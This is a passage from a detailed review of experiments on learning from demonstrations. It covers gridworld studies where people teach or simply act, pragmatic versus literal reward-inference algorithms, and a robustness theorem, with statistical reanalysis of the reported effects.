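Both the 2018 paper and the 2021 paper, which reports the same experiment, describe these results as increases in accuracy of "1.5 times" and "1.14 times". This is misleading because the multipliers apply to the odds of a correct answer. If 75% of answers are correct, the odds are 75 to 25, or 3. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 gives 4.5, which is an accuracy of 4.5 / (1 + 4.5), or about 82%. Multiplying the accuracy itself by 1.5 would give 112%, which is impossible.

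The same multiplier adds fewer percentage points when people are already doing well. The last column here is for the jumper task:

| Accuracy to start with | With a Show path, coloured tiles (odds × 1.5) | With the hint, coloured tiles (odds × 1.14) | With a Show path, jumpers (odds × 2.46) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 53% | 71% |
| 75% | 82% | 77% | 88% |
| 90% | 93% | 91% | 96% |

The benefit of Show paths is reasonably well supported. The 95% interval for its odds ratio runs from about 1.2 to 1.85, so an observer who would have been right 75% of the time would be right between 78% and 85% of the time. The hint's interval runs from barely above 1 to about 1.3. If the hint's true effect equals the estimate, an identical experiment would reach p < .05 only about half the time.

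Ho and colleagues found no significant interaction between the hint and the type of demonstration (coefficient 0.09, standard error 0.14, p = .52). Assuming the usual coding of the groups, the hint multiplied the odds by an estimated factor of about 1.19 for Show demonstrations and 1.09 for Do demonstrations. One would expect a larger effect for Show demonstrations if people read real lessons pragmatically, but the experiment was too small to distinguish a difference of this size from chance.

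We also can't tell from the better accuracy with Show paths how observers reached their answers. They might have used a simple rule that a colour is safe if the marker touched it and dangerous if it didn't. On the eight-square board from the introduction, an observer using this rule would always be right if the teacher crossed every safe colour and no dangerous one. The same observer would average 50% correct over the four reward functions when watching a points-only player who always walks along the bottom row. So Show paths are better evidence even for someone who never thinks about what the player wants. The rule also gives the same answers with or without the hint.

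The hint raised observers' confidence about as much as Show demonstrations did, but it raised their accuracy only about a third as much. Confidence rose by 3.6 points out of 100 with the hint and by 3.3 with Show demonstrations. Both increases were statistically significant but small compared with the variation in confidence between observers, which had a standard deviation of about 14 points. People who think a demonstration is meant to teach them may become surer of their answers without becoming much more accurate.

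### Sixteen rounds with the same partner

For the jumper task, Ho and colleagues recruited 320 observers, four for each of the 80 demonstrators. Two of the four read a hint that the demonstrator was trying to show them whether the jumpers were strong or weak. Every observer watched all 16 of one demonstrator's rounds and could replay each recording. After each round, they said whether the jumpers were strong or weak, and they gained 5 cents for a right answer or lost 5 cents for a wrong one.

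Show demonstrations helped more here than in the coloured-tile task. The coefficient of 0.90 implies that they multiplied the odds of a correct answer by *e*^0.90, or 2.46, with a 95% interval from about 1.7 to 3.5. The paper reports 2.31, which corresponds to a coefficient of 0.84. The mismatch hardly matters, because the two multipliers would raise a starting accuracy of 75% to 88% and 87%.

The hint, however, had no detectable effect on accuracy (coefficient −0.01, standard error 0.10, p = .90), and neither the hint nor the type of demonstration significantly affected confidence.

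Ho and colleagues suggest that the hint may have failed because observers had only two possibilities to consider instead of eight, and because the difference between Do and Show demonstrations left little room for anything else to have an effect. The number of possibilities can't fully explain the result, because every question in both tasks had two possible answers. But having several colours does give a pragmatic observer more evidence, because a colour that the teacher skips is also a clue. With jumpers there is only one fact to teach, so the teacher can't leave out one fact while teaching another.

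A lack of room for improvement is a less convincing explanation. Observers made more mistakes with Do demonstrations, so the hint should have helped with those at least. The estimates differ slightly in the opposite direction, with a coefficient of about −0.05 for Do demonstrations and 0.03 for Show demonstrations, though neither is precise enough to rule out a modest benefit.

Another possibility is that the observers worked out for themselves what their partner was doing. Over 16 rounds with the same person, they had many chances to notice that their partner kept going out of their way to jump, whereas the coloured-tile observers saw only one round. Ho and colleagues' data could give a first indication, because if this explanation is right, any benefit of the hint should be largest in the first few rounds. But a benefit as small as the one for coloured tiles would be hard to find this way.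 Detecting a rise from 75% to 77% four times in five requires roughly 10,000 judgments, and 320 observers provide only 320 first-round answers.

The difference between the jumper and coloured-tile estimates may also be due to chance (p is about .25). The 95% interval for the hint in the jumper task runs from about 0.8 to 1.2, which includes the 1.14 from the coloured-tile task.

The confidence result is also weak evidence that nothing changed. If confidence varied as much among the jumper observers as among the coloured-tile observers, the difference between two groups of 160 would have a standard error of at least 1.6 points. A true rise of 3.5 points would then reach significance only about 60% of the time.

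### Recognising a lesson without a hint

Ho and colleagues' 2021 program models how an observer could recognise teaching without a hint. It starts with uncertainty about both the board and the demonstrator's aim. It also learned more from the Show group's paths than from the Do group's, giving the right answer a final probability that was 23 percentage points higher for coloured tiles and 9 points higher for jumpers.

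A simplified example with one orange tile shows how this works. Suppose a player who only wants points steps onto orange 13% of the time if it is safe and 2% if it is dangerous, as in the introduction. A teacher steps onto it 80% of the time if it is safe and 2% if it is dangerous. The observer starts at 50–50 both on whether orange is safe and on whether the player is teaching, so all four combinations are equally likely.

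When the marker steps onto orange, the combinations in which orange is safe get weights of 0.13 for a doer and 0.80 for a teacher, and the two in which it isn't safe get 0.02 each. The four weights add up to 0.97. The belief that orange is safe is (0.13 + 0.80) / 0.97, or 96%, and the belief that the player is teaching is (0.80 + 0.02) / 0.97, or 85%.

| Observer | Belief that orange is safe, after a step onto it | Belief that orange is safe, after the marker walks past |
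|---|---|---|
| Literal: sure the player is only doing the task | 87% | 47% |
| Unsure of the player's aim | 96% | 35% |
| Pragmatic: sure the player is teaching | 98% | 17% |

When the marker steps onto orange, the unsure observer already gets most of the benefit of pragmatic reading, because the step itself is a sign of teaching. A hint could raise the belief that orange is safe only from 96% to 98%. When the marker walks past orange, the hint changes that belief much more, from 35% to 17%, but an observer who has to choose between "safe" and "dangerous" would sensibly answer "dangerous" either way. The hint would make this observer more confident without changing the answer, much as it increased confidence more than accuracy in the coloured-tile experiment.

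This suggests that the two-way labels were too coarse to measure the hint's effect. A new study could ask observers for the probability that each colour is safe and pay them more the closer their answers are to the truth.

In this example, a false hint can also mislead the observer. If orange is safe and a player who only wants points walks past it, an observer who believes the hint ends up giving orange a 17% chance of being safe, which is further from the truth than the literal observer's estimate.

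Knowing that someone is teaching can matter much more when their actions are brief and ambiguous. Ho and colleagues reanalysed a 2012 experiment by Lucas Butler and Ellen Markman in which an adult who was tidying up placed a block on some paperclips, which stuck to it. Four-year-olds who first heard "Look, watch this" later explored similar blocks for longer, and tried more often to pick up paperclips with them, than those who saw the adult do this silently. Three-year-olds didn't show this pattern. In Ho and colleagues' model, a literal observer treats the odd placement as noise, while a pragmatic observer treats it as deliberate evidence that such blocks are magnetic.

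*Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action* reports a similar result for word learning. Listeners made much the same pragmatic inferences from gaze and pointing as from speech, but they did not make the inference when the movements before the speaker's words weren't part of an intentional attempt to communicate. A gridworld teacher makes many moves, any of which can reveal that they are teaching, whereas a block touches some paperclips only once and a speaker points only once.

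### Inefficient movement as a sign of communication

In *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022) showed people a moving point that stood for a person walking and asked whether the person was trying to communicate with someone watching from above. The further the path departed from the shortest route, the more communicative people judged it. The correlation across 23 paths was 0.80, and it was 0.87 in a replication. Repeating a movement also raised the ratings.

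However, when the researchers drew walls that explained why the walker had to take the same odd route, the average rating fell from 4.6 to 3.0 on a 7-point scale, so the route's shape alone did not account for the higher rating. In the coloured-tile task, danger can explain a detour just as a wall can, so an observer who sees the marker go around a purple square doesn't know whether the demonstrator is teaching or just avoiding a loss. Stepping back and forth between two colours is harder to explain as avoiding a loss.

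Royka and colleagues also built a program that calculates how unlikely a path is for someone heading towards any place on the board. It predicted people's ratings well (a correlation of 0.77), but underestimated how communicative they found paths that went out and came back along the same route. The researchers attribute this to how quickly retracing reveals that the walker isn't trying to get anywhere.

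This offers another reason for the loops in the Show group. Demonstrators may loop to tell the observer that this is a lesson, as well as to add evidence about the colours, as in the belief-planning model. Ho and colleagues mention demonstrators who signal that they are signalling as a possible extension of their model. Loops meant to announce a lesson should come early in the path and on any safe squares, while loops meant as evidence should stay on the colours that the observer is still unsure about.

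Royka and colleagues found similar effects with a woman's hand movements. People in the United States watched her either make an ordinary movement, such as wiping her hands, or repeat a displaced version of it three times. They then guessed whether someone else was in the room. They guessed that she had company for 95% of the repeated, displaced movements and that she was alone for 75% of the ordinary ones. Among the Tsimane', a farming and foraging people in the Bolivian Amazon, the figures were 79% and 68%. People therefore don't seem to need familiarity with computer games or online experiments to recognise communication from movement, though the weaker results among the Tsimane' may partly reflect how they understood the task.

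Inefficiency has other explanations too. *Infants are sensitive to the social signaling value of shared inefficient behaviors* points out that adults often explain a movement that achieves nothing by assuming that the movement itself is the goal, as in dancing. An observer of a gridworld loop might likewise conclude that the partner was playing around. Royka and colleagues found that people returned to communicative explanations when somebody was there to watch the mover. The hint in the gridworld experiments tells observers both that the partner knows about them and that the partner is trying to teach. A third group could be told only that the partner knows they are watching. If that group did as well as the group with the full hint, observers would only need to know that the partner was aware of them to infer the teaching from the path.

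Royka and colleagues acknowledge that their studies treat practical and communicative goals as alternatives, whereas a gridworld teacher pursues both. In *Communicating through Acting*, Gong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how the two goals combine. They showed 30 students one-second videos of a woman making movements such as drinking from a mug, with the mug in her hand, on the table within reach, or missing. The students rated the movements most communicative when the object was on the table (5.3 out of 7), less so when she was holding it (4.2) and least when it was missing (3.9). They identified the intended action 85% of the time when the object was on the table, but only 42% of the time when it was missing.

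If inefficiency alone made a movement look communicative, the version with no object should have looked the most communicative. Gong and colleagues conclude that viewers must recognise the practical goal and notice that the person isn't pursuing it well. A Show path fits this description because the marker is clearly heading for the goal but clearly not taking the best route. The analogy isn't perfect, since the woman never drinks from the mug on the table, while the marker does reach the goal.

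*Expectation violations signal goals in novel human communication* (Buidze, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) tests whether surprising moves communicate a goal, using a game closer to the gridworld tasks. A sender moves a token across a grid to their own goal and must use the path to show a receiver where the receiver's hidden goal is. If the receiver identifies it correctly, both earn 10 points minus the number of steps the sender took. The researchers ran the game with 29 pairs and then with another 31, for 120 rounds per pair.

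| Sender's path | Receiver correct, first sample | Receiver correct, second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the route to touch the receiver's goal, then carries on | 87% | 88% |
| Goes back and forth between the receiver's goal and the next square | 63% | 76% |
| Passes through the receiver's goal without marking it | 42% | 29% |

Senders used back-and-forth moves even though each extra step lost them a point, so the free steps in the coloured-tile task aren't the only reason people repeat moves. Buidze and colleagues found that receivers' pupils widened more at moves that were more surprising under their model. The accuracy figures probably exaggerate the benefit of surprising paths, because senders used the other two kinds of path more often in the harder rounds, where the receiver's goal lay on the direct route.

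The receivers knew that every path contained a message, so this game tests how people interpret a signal, not how they recognise that there is one. A direct test of recognition would be to replay the gridworld recordings without a hint and ask observers, after each one, how likely it is that the partner was teaching. Comparing their answers with the probabilities from Ho and colleagues' model of an unsure observer would show whether people pick up on the same moves. The test would also show whether the observers who realise the partner is teaching are the ones who get the colours right.

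## Recovering the reward by algorithm

The designer of a program that infers rewards from behaviour chooses which demonstrations to give it and, separately, what it should assume about the person who made them. The demonstrations can come from someone who is teaching the task or someone who is only doing it. The program can be a literal observer, which assumes the person is only doing the task, or a pragmatic observer, which assumes the person is teaching. Either observer can be used with either kind of demonstration.

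### Giving Show paths to a standard algorithm

In 2016, Ho and colleagues tested the first choice with maximum-likelihood IRL, which they described as state of the art at the time. The Bayesian observers in the coloured-tile task choose from a list of eight reward functions. Maximum-likelihood IRL has no such list. It gives each colour a weight, meaning the points for entering a square of that colour, and looks for the weights *w* that make the recorded moves most probable:

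$$\hat{w} = \arg\max_{w} \sum_t \ln P(a_t \mid s_t, w)$$

The program starts with a guess at the weights and uses the softmax rule to calculate how probable the recorded moves would be. It then uses gradient ascent, repeatedly shifting every weight slightly in the direction that makes those moves more probable. The formula doesn't account for the possibility that the demonstrator is teaching, so the program is a literal observer.

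On the eight-square board from the introduction, the probabilities of two possible moves from the white square to the right of START depend on the weight for orange like this:

| Weight for orange | Up, onto orange | Right, towards the goal |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 29% | 60% |
| 0 | 13% | 73% |
| −1 | 5% | 80% |
| −2 | 2% | 83% |
| −10 | almost 0 | 85% |

If the marker steps onto orange, raising orange's weight improves the fit. Ho and colleagues capped every colour's weight at 0, so the program would settle on 0, which is correct if orange is safe. If the marker goes right instead, lowering the weight keeps improving the fit, so there is no best value. The program then ends up with a negative number that depends on its first guess and how long it runs, even if orange is safe.

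The limit at zero helps the Show paths in particular. If a teacher loops over orange five times, a literal program without the limit would assign orange squares a positive reward. The limit stops the weight at zero, which is the correct value. Outside an experiment, a designer often won't know that the harmless features of a task are worth nothing, so the program wouldn't have this limit.

Ho and colleagues measured the distance between the learned weights and the true ones. The distance was smaller when the program learned from Show paths than from Do paths, and the same was true of paths generated by their models. They plot the average distances but report no significance test, so it is unclear how reliable the advantage is. A baseline would also help. If they used straight-line distance, a program that set every colour to −1 without watching anybody would be √3, or about 1.73, from each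 of the eight true reward functions.

Distance from the true weights also doesn't fully measure how useful the learned weights are. A program that gives a dangerous colour −6 instead of −2 is 4 points out, but it will still avoid that colour on most boards, as it should. Testing the program on new boards with its learned weights would show how much its errors matter.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that even unlimited feedback from a single environment can leave the reward function ambiguous. Suppose the quickest route on a board starts by crossing an orange square and takes three moves, while every other route takes five. With γ at 0.9, the goal is worth 8.1 points by the short route and 6.56 by a longer one, so a player should cross orange if doing so loses 1 point and go around if it loses 2. On a board where orange is out of the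 way, the player avoids it in both cases, so no number of efficient paths on that board would show which penalty applies.

The paper therefore proposes an algorithm that chooses the boards as well as the feedback. It also finds that with unlimited data, comparisons between behaviours narrow down the reward function most, but demonstrations are more efficient per query when queries are limited. These results support using demonstrations in small studies, but they also mean that collecting more people's paths on the one coloured-tile layout has limited value for learning exact rewards.

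### What to conclude from a walk on the pavement

The second choice is harder. In Milli and Dragan's example of the robot that is unsure whether grass is fine, a literal observer starts at 50–50 and lowers the probability that it's fine to one in three after seeing someone take the pavement. A pragmatic observer lowers it to zero, because a teacher would have taken the grass if it were fine.

We can score the four pairings by the average squared error of the robot's final belief, counting the truth as 1 if grass is fine and 0 if it isn't. Lower is better, and a robot that ignores the person and stays at 50% scores 0.25.

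| Observer | Person | Belief that grass is fine, after pavement | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Teaching | 0 | 0 |
| Literal | Teaching | 1/3 | 0.056 |
| Literal | Just walking | 1/3 | 0.167 |
| Pragmatic | Just walking | 0 | 0.25 |

With an ordinary walker, the pragmatic observer does no better overall than if it had not watched. It is right more often than chance, but it is completely certain when it is wrong.

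That certainty also makes the mistake hard to correct. If the same walker crosses the grass the next day, the literal observer's belief goes from 1/3 to 1. The pragmatic observer has already ruled out the only possibility under which anyone would walk on the grass, so applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing zero by zero. Real programs avoid this by allowing for some noise, but they can still need a lot of evidence to recover.

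### Why a literal observer is the safer choice

Milli and Dragan prove that the order in this table holds for any cooperative game in which the person and the robot share a payoff. Let *U(H, R)* be their payoff when the person behaves as *H* and the robot as *R*. Call the ordinary person *H*₀ and the teacher *H*₁. The literal robot *R*₀ does as well as possible with *H*₀, and the pragmatic robot *R*₁ does as well as possible with *H*₁. Then:

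1. *U(H*₁*, R*₁*)* ≥ *U(H*₁*, R*₀*)*, because *R*₁ is the best response to a teacher.
2. *U(H*₁*, R*₀*)* ≥ *U(H*₀*, R*₀*)*, because teaching a literal robot doesn't lower the payoff.
3. *U(H*₀*, R*₀*)* ≥ *U(H*₀*, R*₁*)*, because *R*₀ is the best response to an ordinary person.

So a literal robot with a teacher does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with an ordinary person. The proof holds even if the person teaches badly, as long as trying to teach does no harm on average. Its assumptions about the robot are much stronger, since the robot must have an accurate model of the person it expects and respond perfectly to that model.

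The theorem compares payoffs, but a designer who doesn't know whether a person will be teaching needs to compare losses, so the theorem doesn't show that the literal robot is always the right choice. In the grass example, treating a teacher literally adds 0.056 to the error, while treating an ordinary walker as a teacher adds 0.083. The pragmatic robot therefore has a lower average error if more than 60% of people teach. In another task the threshold could be much higher or lower.

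The literal robot's worst case is at least as good as the pragmatic robot's. Its lowest payoff with these two kinds of people is *U(H*₀*, R*₀*)*, while the pragmatic robot's lowest payoff is *U(H*₀*, R*₁*)*, which can't be higher. A designer who mainly wants to avoid bad outcomes therefore has a reason to choose the literal robot, even without knowing how many people teach.

### The coloured-tile paths with both observers

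Milli and Dragan then tested both observers on the recorded coloured-tile paths. Each observer started with equal probabilities for all eight reward functions, updated them based on a path and selected the most probable function. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The pragmatic observer used the belief-planning model with the parameters that Ho and colleagues had chosen in 2018 to make simulated paths look like people's.

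These are the rankings by accuracy:

| Rank | Predicted by the theorem | Found with the recorded paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pragmatic observer, teacher | Literal observer, Show group |
| 2 | Literal observer, teacher | Pragmatic observer, Show group |
| 3 | Literal observer, ordinary person | Literal observer, Do group |
| 4 | Pragmatic observer, ordinary person | Pragmatic observer, Do group |

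The literal observer with Show paths was significantly more accurate than the pragmatic observer with Do paths, as the theorem predicts. Surprisingly, even with Show paths, the pragmatic observer, which assumes that people are teaching, was slightly less accurate than the literal observer. The difference wasn't significant, so it doesn't establish that literal observers are better with teachers, but the pragmatic observer didn't have the clear advantage it was supposed to have.

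Both observers also rank higher with the Show paths than either does with the Do paths. On these data, getting people to teach seems to matter more than getting the program to expect teaching. Human observers in this task also gained more from Show demonstrations than from the hint that their partner was teaching.

When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated teachers, the pragmatic observer did better than the literal one, as expected. So the program was working properly, and the trouble came from some difference between the simulated teachers and real ones.

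### Teachers who only sometimes teach

Milli and Dragan's first suspicion was that some people in the Show group weren't really teaching. They checked which model described each person better. The doing-only model won for 89.7% of the Do group, but the teaching model won for only 70.0% of the Show group. (The second figure can't be a share of the 29 Show participants in the original analysis. It would fit 21 people out of 30, so the two papers may have excluded different people.)

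They then simulated a Show group in which 70% of demonstrations came from the teaching model and the rest from the doing model. The pragmatic observer's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal observer's hardly changed.

People could also switch between teaching and doing within a path. To allow for this, Milli and Dragan built a model in which each move comes from the teaching model with probability α and from the doing model otherwise. (This α is unrelated to the one in the trajectory model.) The best single value for the Show group was 0.5. When they estimated α separately for each person, the values tended to cluster around two levels, which suggests that some people taught much more consistently than others. The pragmatic observer still got 97% of simulated demonstrations right with everyone's α set to 0.5, and 90% with the individual values.

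The mixture fitted the Show paths far better than either pure model, even when α was 0.01 or 0.99. This is probably because each pure model gives some of the moves people made a probability near zero, not because people teach on exactly 1% of their moves. If the teaching model gives a move a probability of one in a million and the doing model gives it one half, adding just 1% of the doing model makes the move about 5,000 times as probable. The improved fit may therefore come partly from avoiding near-zero probabilities, and it isn't a good measure of how often people teach.

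Part-time teaching also doesn't fully explain the result. Even after losing ten points, the simulated pragmatic observer was ahead of the literal one, but with real people it was slightly behind. Milli and Dragan conclude that people depart from the model in other, unknown ways, and that the literal observer is more robust to these.

One candidate explanation is repetition. Under the 2018 parameters, the modelled teacher lingers on safe colours because the imagined observer learns slowly. A person who touches each safe colour once and moves on departs from that model at every safe colour, and the pragmatic observer may infer the wrong reward function from these early departures. Milli and Dragan's analysis doesn't test this, but comparing the observers' mistakes on short and long Show paths could.

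### Better predictions can give worse inferences

The pragmatic observer may fail because its model of people is wrong, so Milli and Dragan gave it the mixture model, which predicted the Show group's moves much better. The observer still inferred the rewards no more accurately than before.

For example, suppose that orange is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that people touch it 80% of the time if it is safe and 20% if it is dangerous. They also make a small loop near the start in 90% of rounds, whatever the colours are. One model predicts the loops correctly but predicts that people touch orange half the time, whether or not it is safe. Another predicts the correct rates of touching orange but predicts loops in only 1% of rounds.

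Suppose a person loops and then touches orange, which is safe. The first model gives this behaviour a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the second gives it 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. The first predicts the behaviour about 56 times better, but an observer who uses it learns nothing about orange and remains 50% confident that it is safe. An observer who uses the second model becomes 80% confident. The second model is equally wrong about loops whether orange is safe or dangerous, so the error cancels out in Bayes' rule.

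Milli and Dragan prove the general point with nine invented data points. Two possible objectives, A and B, lead to three kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Times seen with A | Times seen with B | Model 1: probability under A, B | Model 2: probability under A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 0 | 2/3, 0 | 2/3, 0 |
| x₂ | 1 | 2 | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| x₃ | 0 | 4 | 0, 2/3 | 0, 1/3 |

Model 1 makes the nine behaviours four times as probable as model 2 does. But x₁ and x₃ give the objective away under both models, so only the three cases of x₂ test the inference. Model 1 gives each objective one half there, so its probability of getting all three right is (1/2)³, or 0.125. Model 2 gives A one third and B two thirds, which comes to 1/3 × (2/3)², or 0.148. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3. That would give 0.099 and make model 1 the better one, so it must be a misprint.)

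In this example, model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly and does worse at inference only because B is twice as common as A in the data, while the observer starts at 50–50. With the right starting belief, model 1 would also be the better model for inference. In the coloured-tile experiment, all eight reward functions were equally common, so errors like the one about loops are a more plausible cause of the inference problem there.

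The likelihood-ratio tests in the 2018 and 2021 papers compare how well models predict moves, so they can't show which model a program should use to infer rewards. To choose one, researchers should compare the probability each model assigns to the true reward function given a path, preferably from a person whose data weren't used to fit the model.

### Artificial teachers and learners

The case for pragmatic learning is stronger when the designer controls both the teacher and the learner. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, trained one simulated robot arm to teach another to arrange three blocks. There were 35 possible goals, such as putting two blocks close together or stacking them.

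Suppose the green and red blocks are side by side, the blue one is further away, and the goal is to have blue next to green. If the teacher moves blue to green, blue also ends up close to red, so the learner can't tell which blocks matter. A good teacher moves green to blue instead.

The researchers got this behaviour by giving the teacher an extra reward whenever it reached a goal and could correctly infer that goal from its own movements. In 500 situations where two goals were easy to confuse, this teacher gave ambiguous demonstrations 9% of the time, compared with 64% for a teacher trained only to reach the goals.

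The pragmatic learner received the same kind of extra reward during its own practice. It then interpreted each demonstration by working out which goal would most probably have led it to make those movements itself. These are the percentages of demonstrations whose goal each learner inferred correctly, averaged over five training runs:

| Teacher | Learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 1,000 demonstrations per goal |
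|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Literal | 30.9% | 75.3% |
| Ordinary | Pragmatic | 61.3% | 76.0% |
| Teaching | Literal | 49.6% | 80.0% |
| Teaching | Pragmatic | 69.2% | 84.7% |

With 100 demonstrations per goal, the pragmatic learner did about 30 points better than the literal learner with an ordinary teacher and 20 points better with a good one. It also went on to reach more of the goals, 89% with a good teacher compared with 50% for the literal learner with an ordinary teacher. With 1,000 demonstrations, most of the differences were much smaller.

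The gain with an ordinary teacher doesn't contradict Milli and Dragan's theorem, because Caselles-Dupré and colleagues use "pragmatic" in a different sense. Their learner doesn't assume that the teacher is teaching, so it can't draw false conclusions from that assumption. Instead, it learns to act so that its own goals are easier to infer, and uses its own habits as a guide to the teacher's. This probably works well because the two arms have the same body, goals and type of training. A human teacher's habits may be much less like the robot's.

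The training procedure may also have amplified the gains. The teacher told the learner whether each guess at the goal was right, and the learner kept the demonstration for further training only if it had guessed correctly. A learner that started out slightly better at guessing therefore kept more demonstrations to learn from.

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict the goal directly from labelled demonstrations, without modelling why the teacher moved that way. On the good teacher's demonstrations, it scored 46% with 100 demonstrations per goal, well below the pragmatic learner, and 82% with 1,000, nearly matching it. The coloured-tile data include only 58 recordings per reward function, half of them from the Do group, so an explicit model of the demonstrator is still likely to be useful there.

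### A robot that can't be corrected

The best argument for making robots pragmatic is that people don't have to passively accept a robot's assumptions. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) had already proposed that a robot should interpret a person's actions as a listener interprets speech, so that the two could develop a way of communicating. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show what can go wrong if a robot doesn't interpret actions this way.

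In one example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks. Each will add one more, and the person goes first. A wide shape needs both new blocks beside the stack. A tall shape needs one beside it and one on top, in either order. Only the person knows which shape they want.

If the person places a block beside the stack, a literal robot reasons as it did about the pavement. Someone who wants the wide shape has to make this move, while someone who wants the tall one makes it half the time. If *b* is the robot's belief in the wide shape before the move, then afterwards it is at most

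$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

however rational the robot thinks the person is. With *b* at 20%, the belief rises to only 33%, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person starts on top instead, the robot takes this as proof that they want the tall shape and finishes it. A person who wants the wide shape has no way to get it. This happens whenever *b* starts below one third.

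A pragmatic robot expects a person who wants the tall shape to start with a block on top, because that is the clearer signal. It therefore takes a block at the side to mean "wide". The person can now get either shape, whatever the robot believed at the start. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible result if the players are fully rational, every goal has its own signal, and signalling carries no penalty.

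The person may not know the code. Suppose people want the wide shape 20% of the time, and the robot's prior is also 20%. The literal robot always builds the tall shape, so it is wrong 20% of the time whether people teach or not. The pragmatic robot is never wrong with a teacher, but it is wrong 40% of the time with an ordinary builder, because half of the ordinary builders who want the tall shape start at the side. The pragmatic robot therefore does better overall than the literal one only if more than half of people teach.

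Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge the worry that pragmatic robots are more sensitive to wrong assumptions about people. They answer that such a robot still responds more to what the person does, which gives the person more control. If the pragmatic robot makes the wrong shape, the person can start on top next time, but with the literal robot they may be unable to get the wide shape whatever they try.

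This is a good reply when people see the results and try again. Milli and Dragan's theorem treats the person's behaviour as fixed, and the coloured-tile demonstrators never found out what anyone had concluded from their paths. However, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac test their method only by calculation, in the two-shape example. Also, in the coloured-tile task, a path over exactly the safe colours signals which ones are safe and usually loses no points, yet the pragmatic observer still gained nothing from real teachers. An experiment could measure whether people would pick up a robot's code after a few mistakes.

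### Working out whether someone is teaching

A program doesn't have to assume in advance whether a demonstrator is teaching or just doing the task. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, objected to robots that assign every person one fixed strategy, and proposed that the robot infer the strategy instead. Ho and colleagues' 2021 program applies the same idea to gridworlds by treating the demonstrator's intent as uncertain.

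In the grass example, a robot can do better by allowing for both kinds of people. Suppose 60% of people teach, the share at which the literal and pragmatic robots tie with an average squared error of 0.10. A robot that knows this share, but not which kind of person it is watching, gives pavement a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if grass is fine. After seeing a walk on the pavement, it puts the probability that grass is fine at 0.2 / 1.2, or one in six, so it doesn't rule this out completely. Its average squared error is 0.083, lower than that of either other robot.

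The robot could do even better by learning about the individual. If it saw the same person on a path where it secretly knew that grass was fine, it could tell from a walk on the pavement that they weren't teaching. In a gridworld study, one or two rounds with known colours could serve the same purpose.

Milli and Dragan's failed repair may not count against this, because they gave the pragmatic observer one mixing probability for the whole group, although their estimates of it varied greatly between people. A fairer test would estimate it separately for each person from that person's other rounds. Even that might not help if neither model describes how people teach.

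Researchers have begun to study whether a language model could do this without being given a model of the teacher, though mostly with words instead of movements. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that these systems need to weigh a source's motives, as people do with the claims in a sales pitch.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Skepticism*, study something closer to the difference between showing and doing. They gave language models a translation exercise in which another player either deliberately corrected the model or accidentally revealed their own attempt, and measured how much the model's confidence changed. The models responded differently to deliberate corrections and accidental reveals. The researchers report further gains from a prompt asking the models to consider whether the other player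 was teaching and what that player stood to win.

This is weak evidence that a language model could tell without help that someone is teaching. The scenario made clear whether the correction was deliberate, and the prompt drew attention to it, much like the hint in the experiments with human observers. The study also used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best models.

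*When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) investigates whether language-model agents can cancel a pragmatic inference that turns out to be mistaken. A robot would need this ability if it had wrongly concluded from one walk on the pavement that grass is off limits.

The coloured-tile recordings would make a good test of both skills. An experimenter could show a language model a path without any hint, then ask for the probability that each colour is safe and the probability that the person is teaching. After each round, the experimenter could reveal which colours were safe and move on to the same person's next path. If the model is learning how this person teaches, its answers should improve over the eight rounds, and by more than when each round comes from a different person.

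## Checking whether the effects hold across rewards, people and tasks

Four papers have now used the coloured-tile recordings, which can make the evidence look broader than it is. This is where each paper's participants came from:

| Paper | Goal task | Coloured-tile task | Jumper task | Human observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2016 | 59 people | 58 people | None | None |
| Ho and colleagues, 2018 | None | The same 58 | None | A new group, for coloured tiles |
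| Milli and Dragan, 2019 | None | The same recordings | None | None |
| Ho and colleagues, 2021 | None | The same 58 | 80 people | The 2018 group again, plus 320 new people for jumpers |

The experiments used three groups of demonstrators, 197 people in total, and two groups of observers, all recruited from Mechanical Turk. None of the four papers tested the goal-task paths on human observers.

Reanalysing the same paths can catch statistical mistakes but can't correct for an unusual sample. If the 29 people in the coloured-tile Show group happened to be keener teachers than most, that would have strengthened the results from the 2016 measures, both later sets of model fits, the human observers and Milli and Dragan's algorithms.

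The 2018 experiment called for 1,856 observers, but they watched only 58 demonstrators, which limits how precisely it can estimate the Show effect. Ho and colleagues estimate that demonstrators differed in how well they taught, with a standard deviation of 0.33 in the log-odds of a correct answer. With 29 demonstrators in each group, those differences alone give the Show effect a standard error of about 0.33 × √(2/29), or 0.09. The actual standard error was 0.11. Adding observers could therefore reduce it only to about 0.09, while adding demonstrators could reduce it much further.

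The 2021 paper also models three experiments from other laboratories in which infants or children watched an adult, including the one with the block and the paperclips. In another, by Király, Csibra and Gergely, an adult switched on a light by touching it with their head. When the adult first looked at the infants and called their names, the infants copied the head movement more often if the adult's hands were free than if the adult was holding a blanket. When the adult didn't address the infants first, the researchers detected no difference. Ho and colleagues explain this as pragmatic reading, in which the infants infer that an adult who is trying to teach, and could have used a hand, must have had a reason to use their head.

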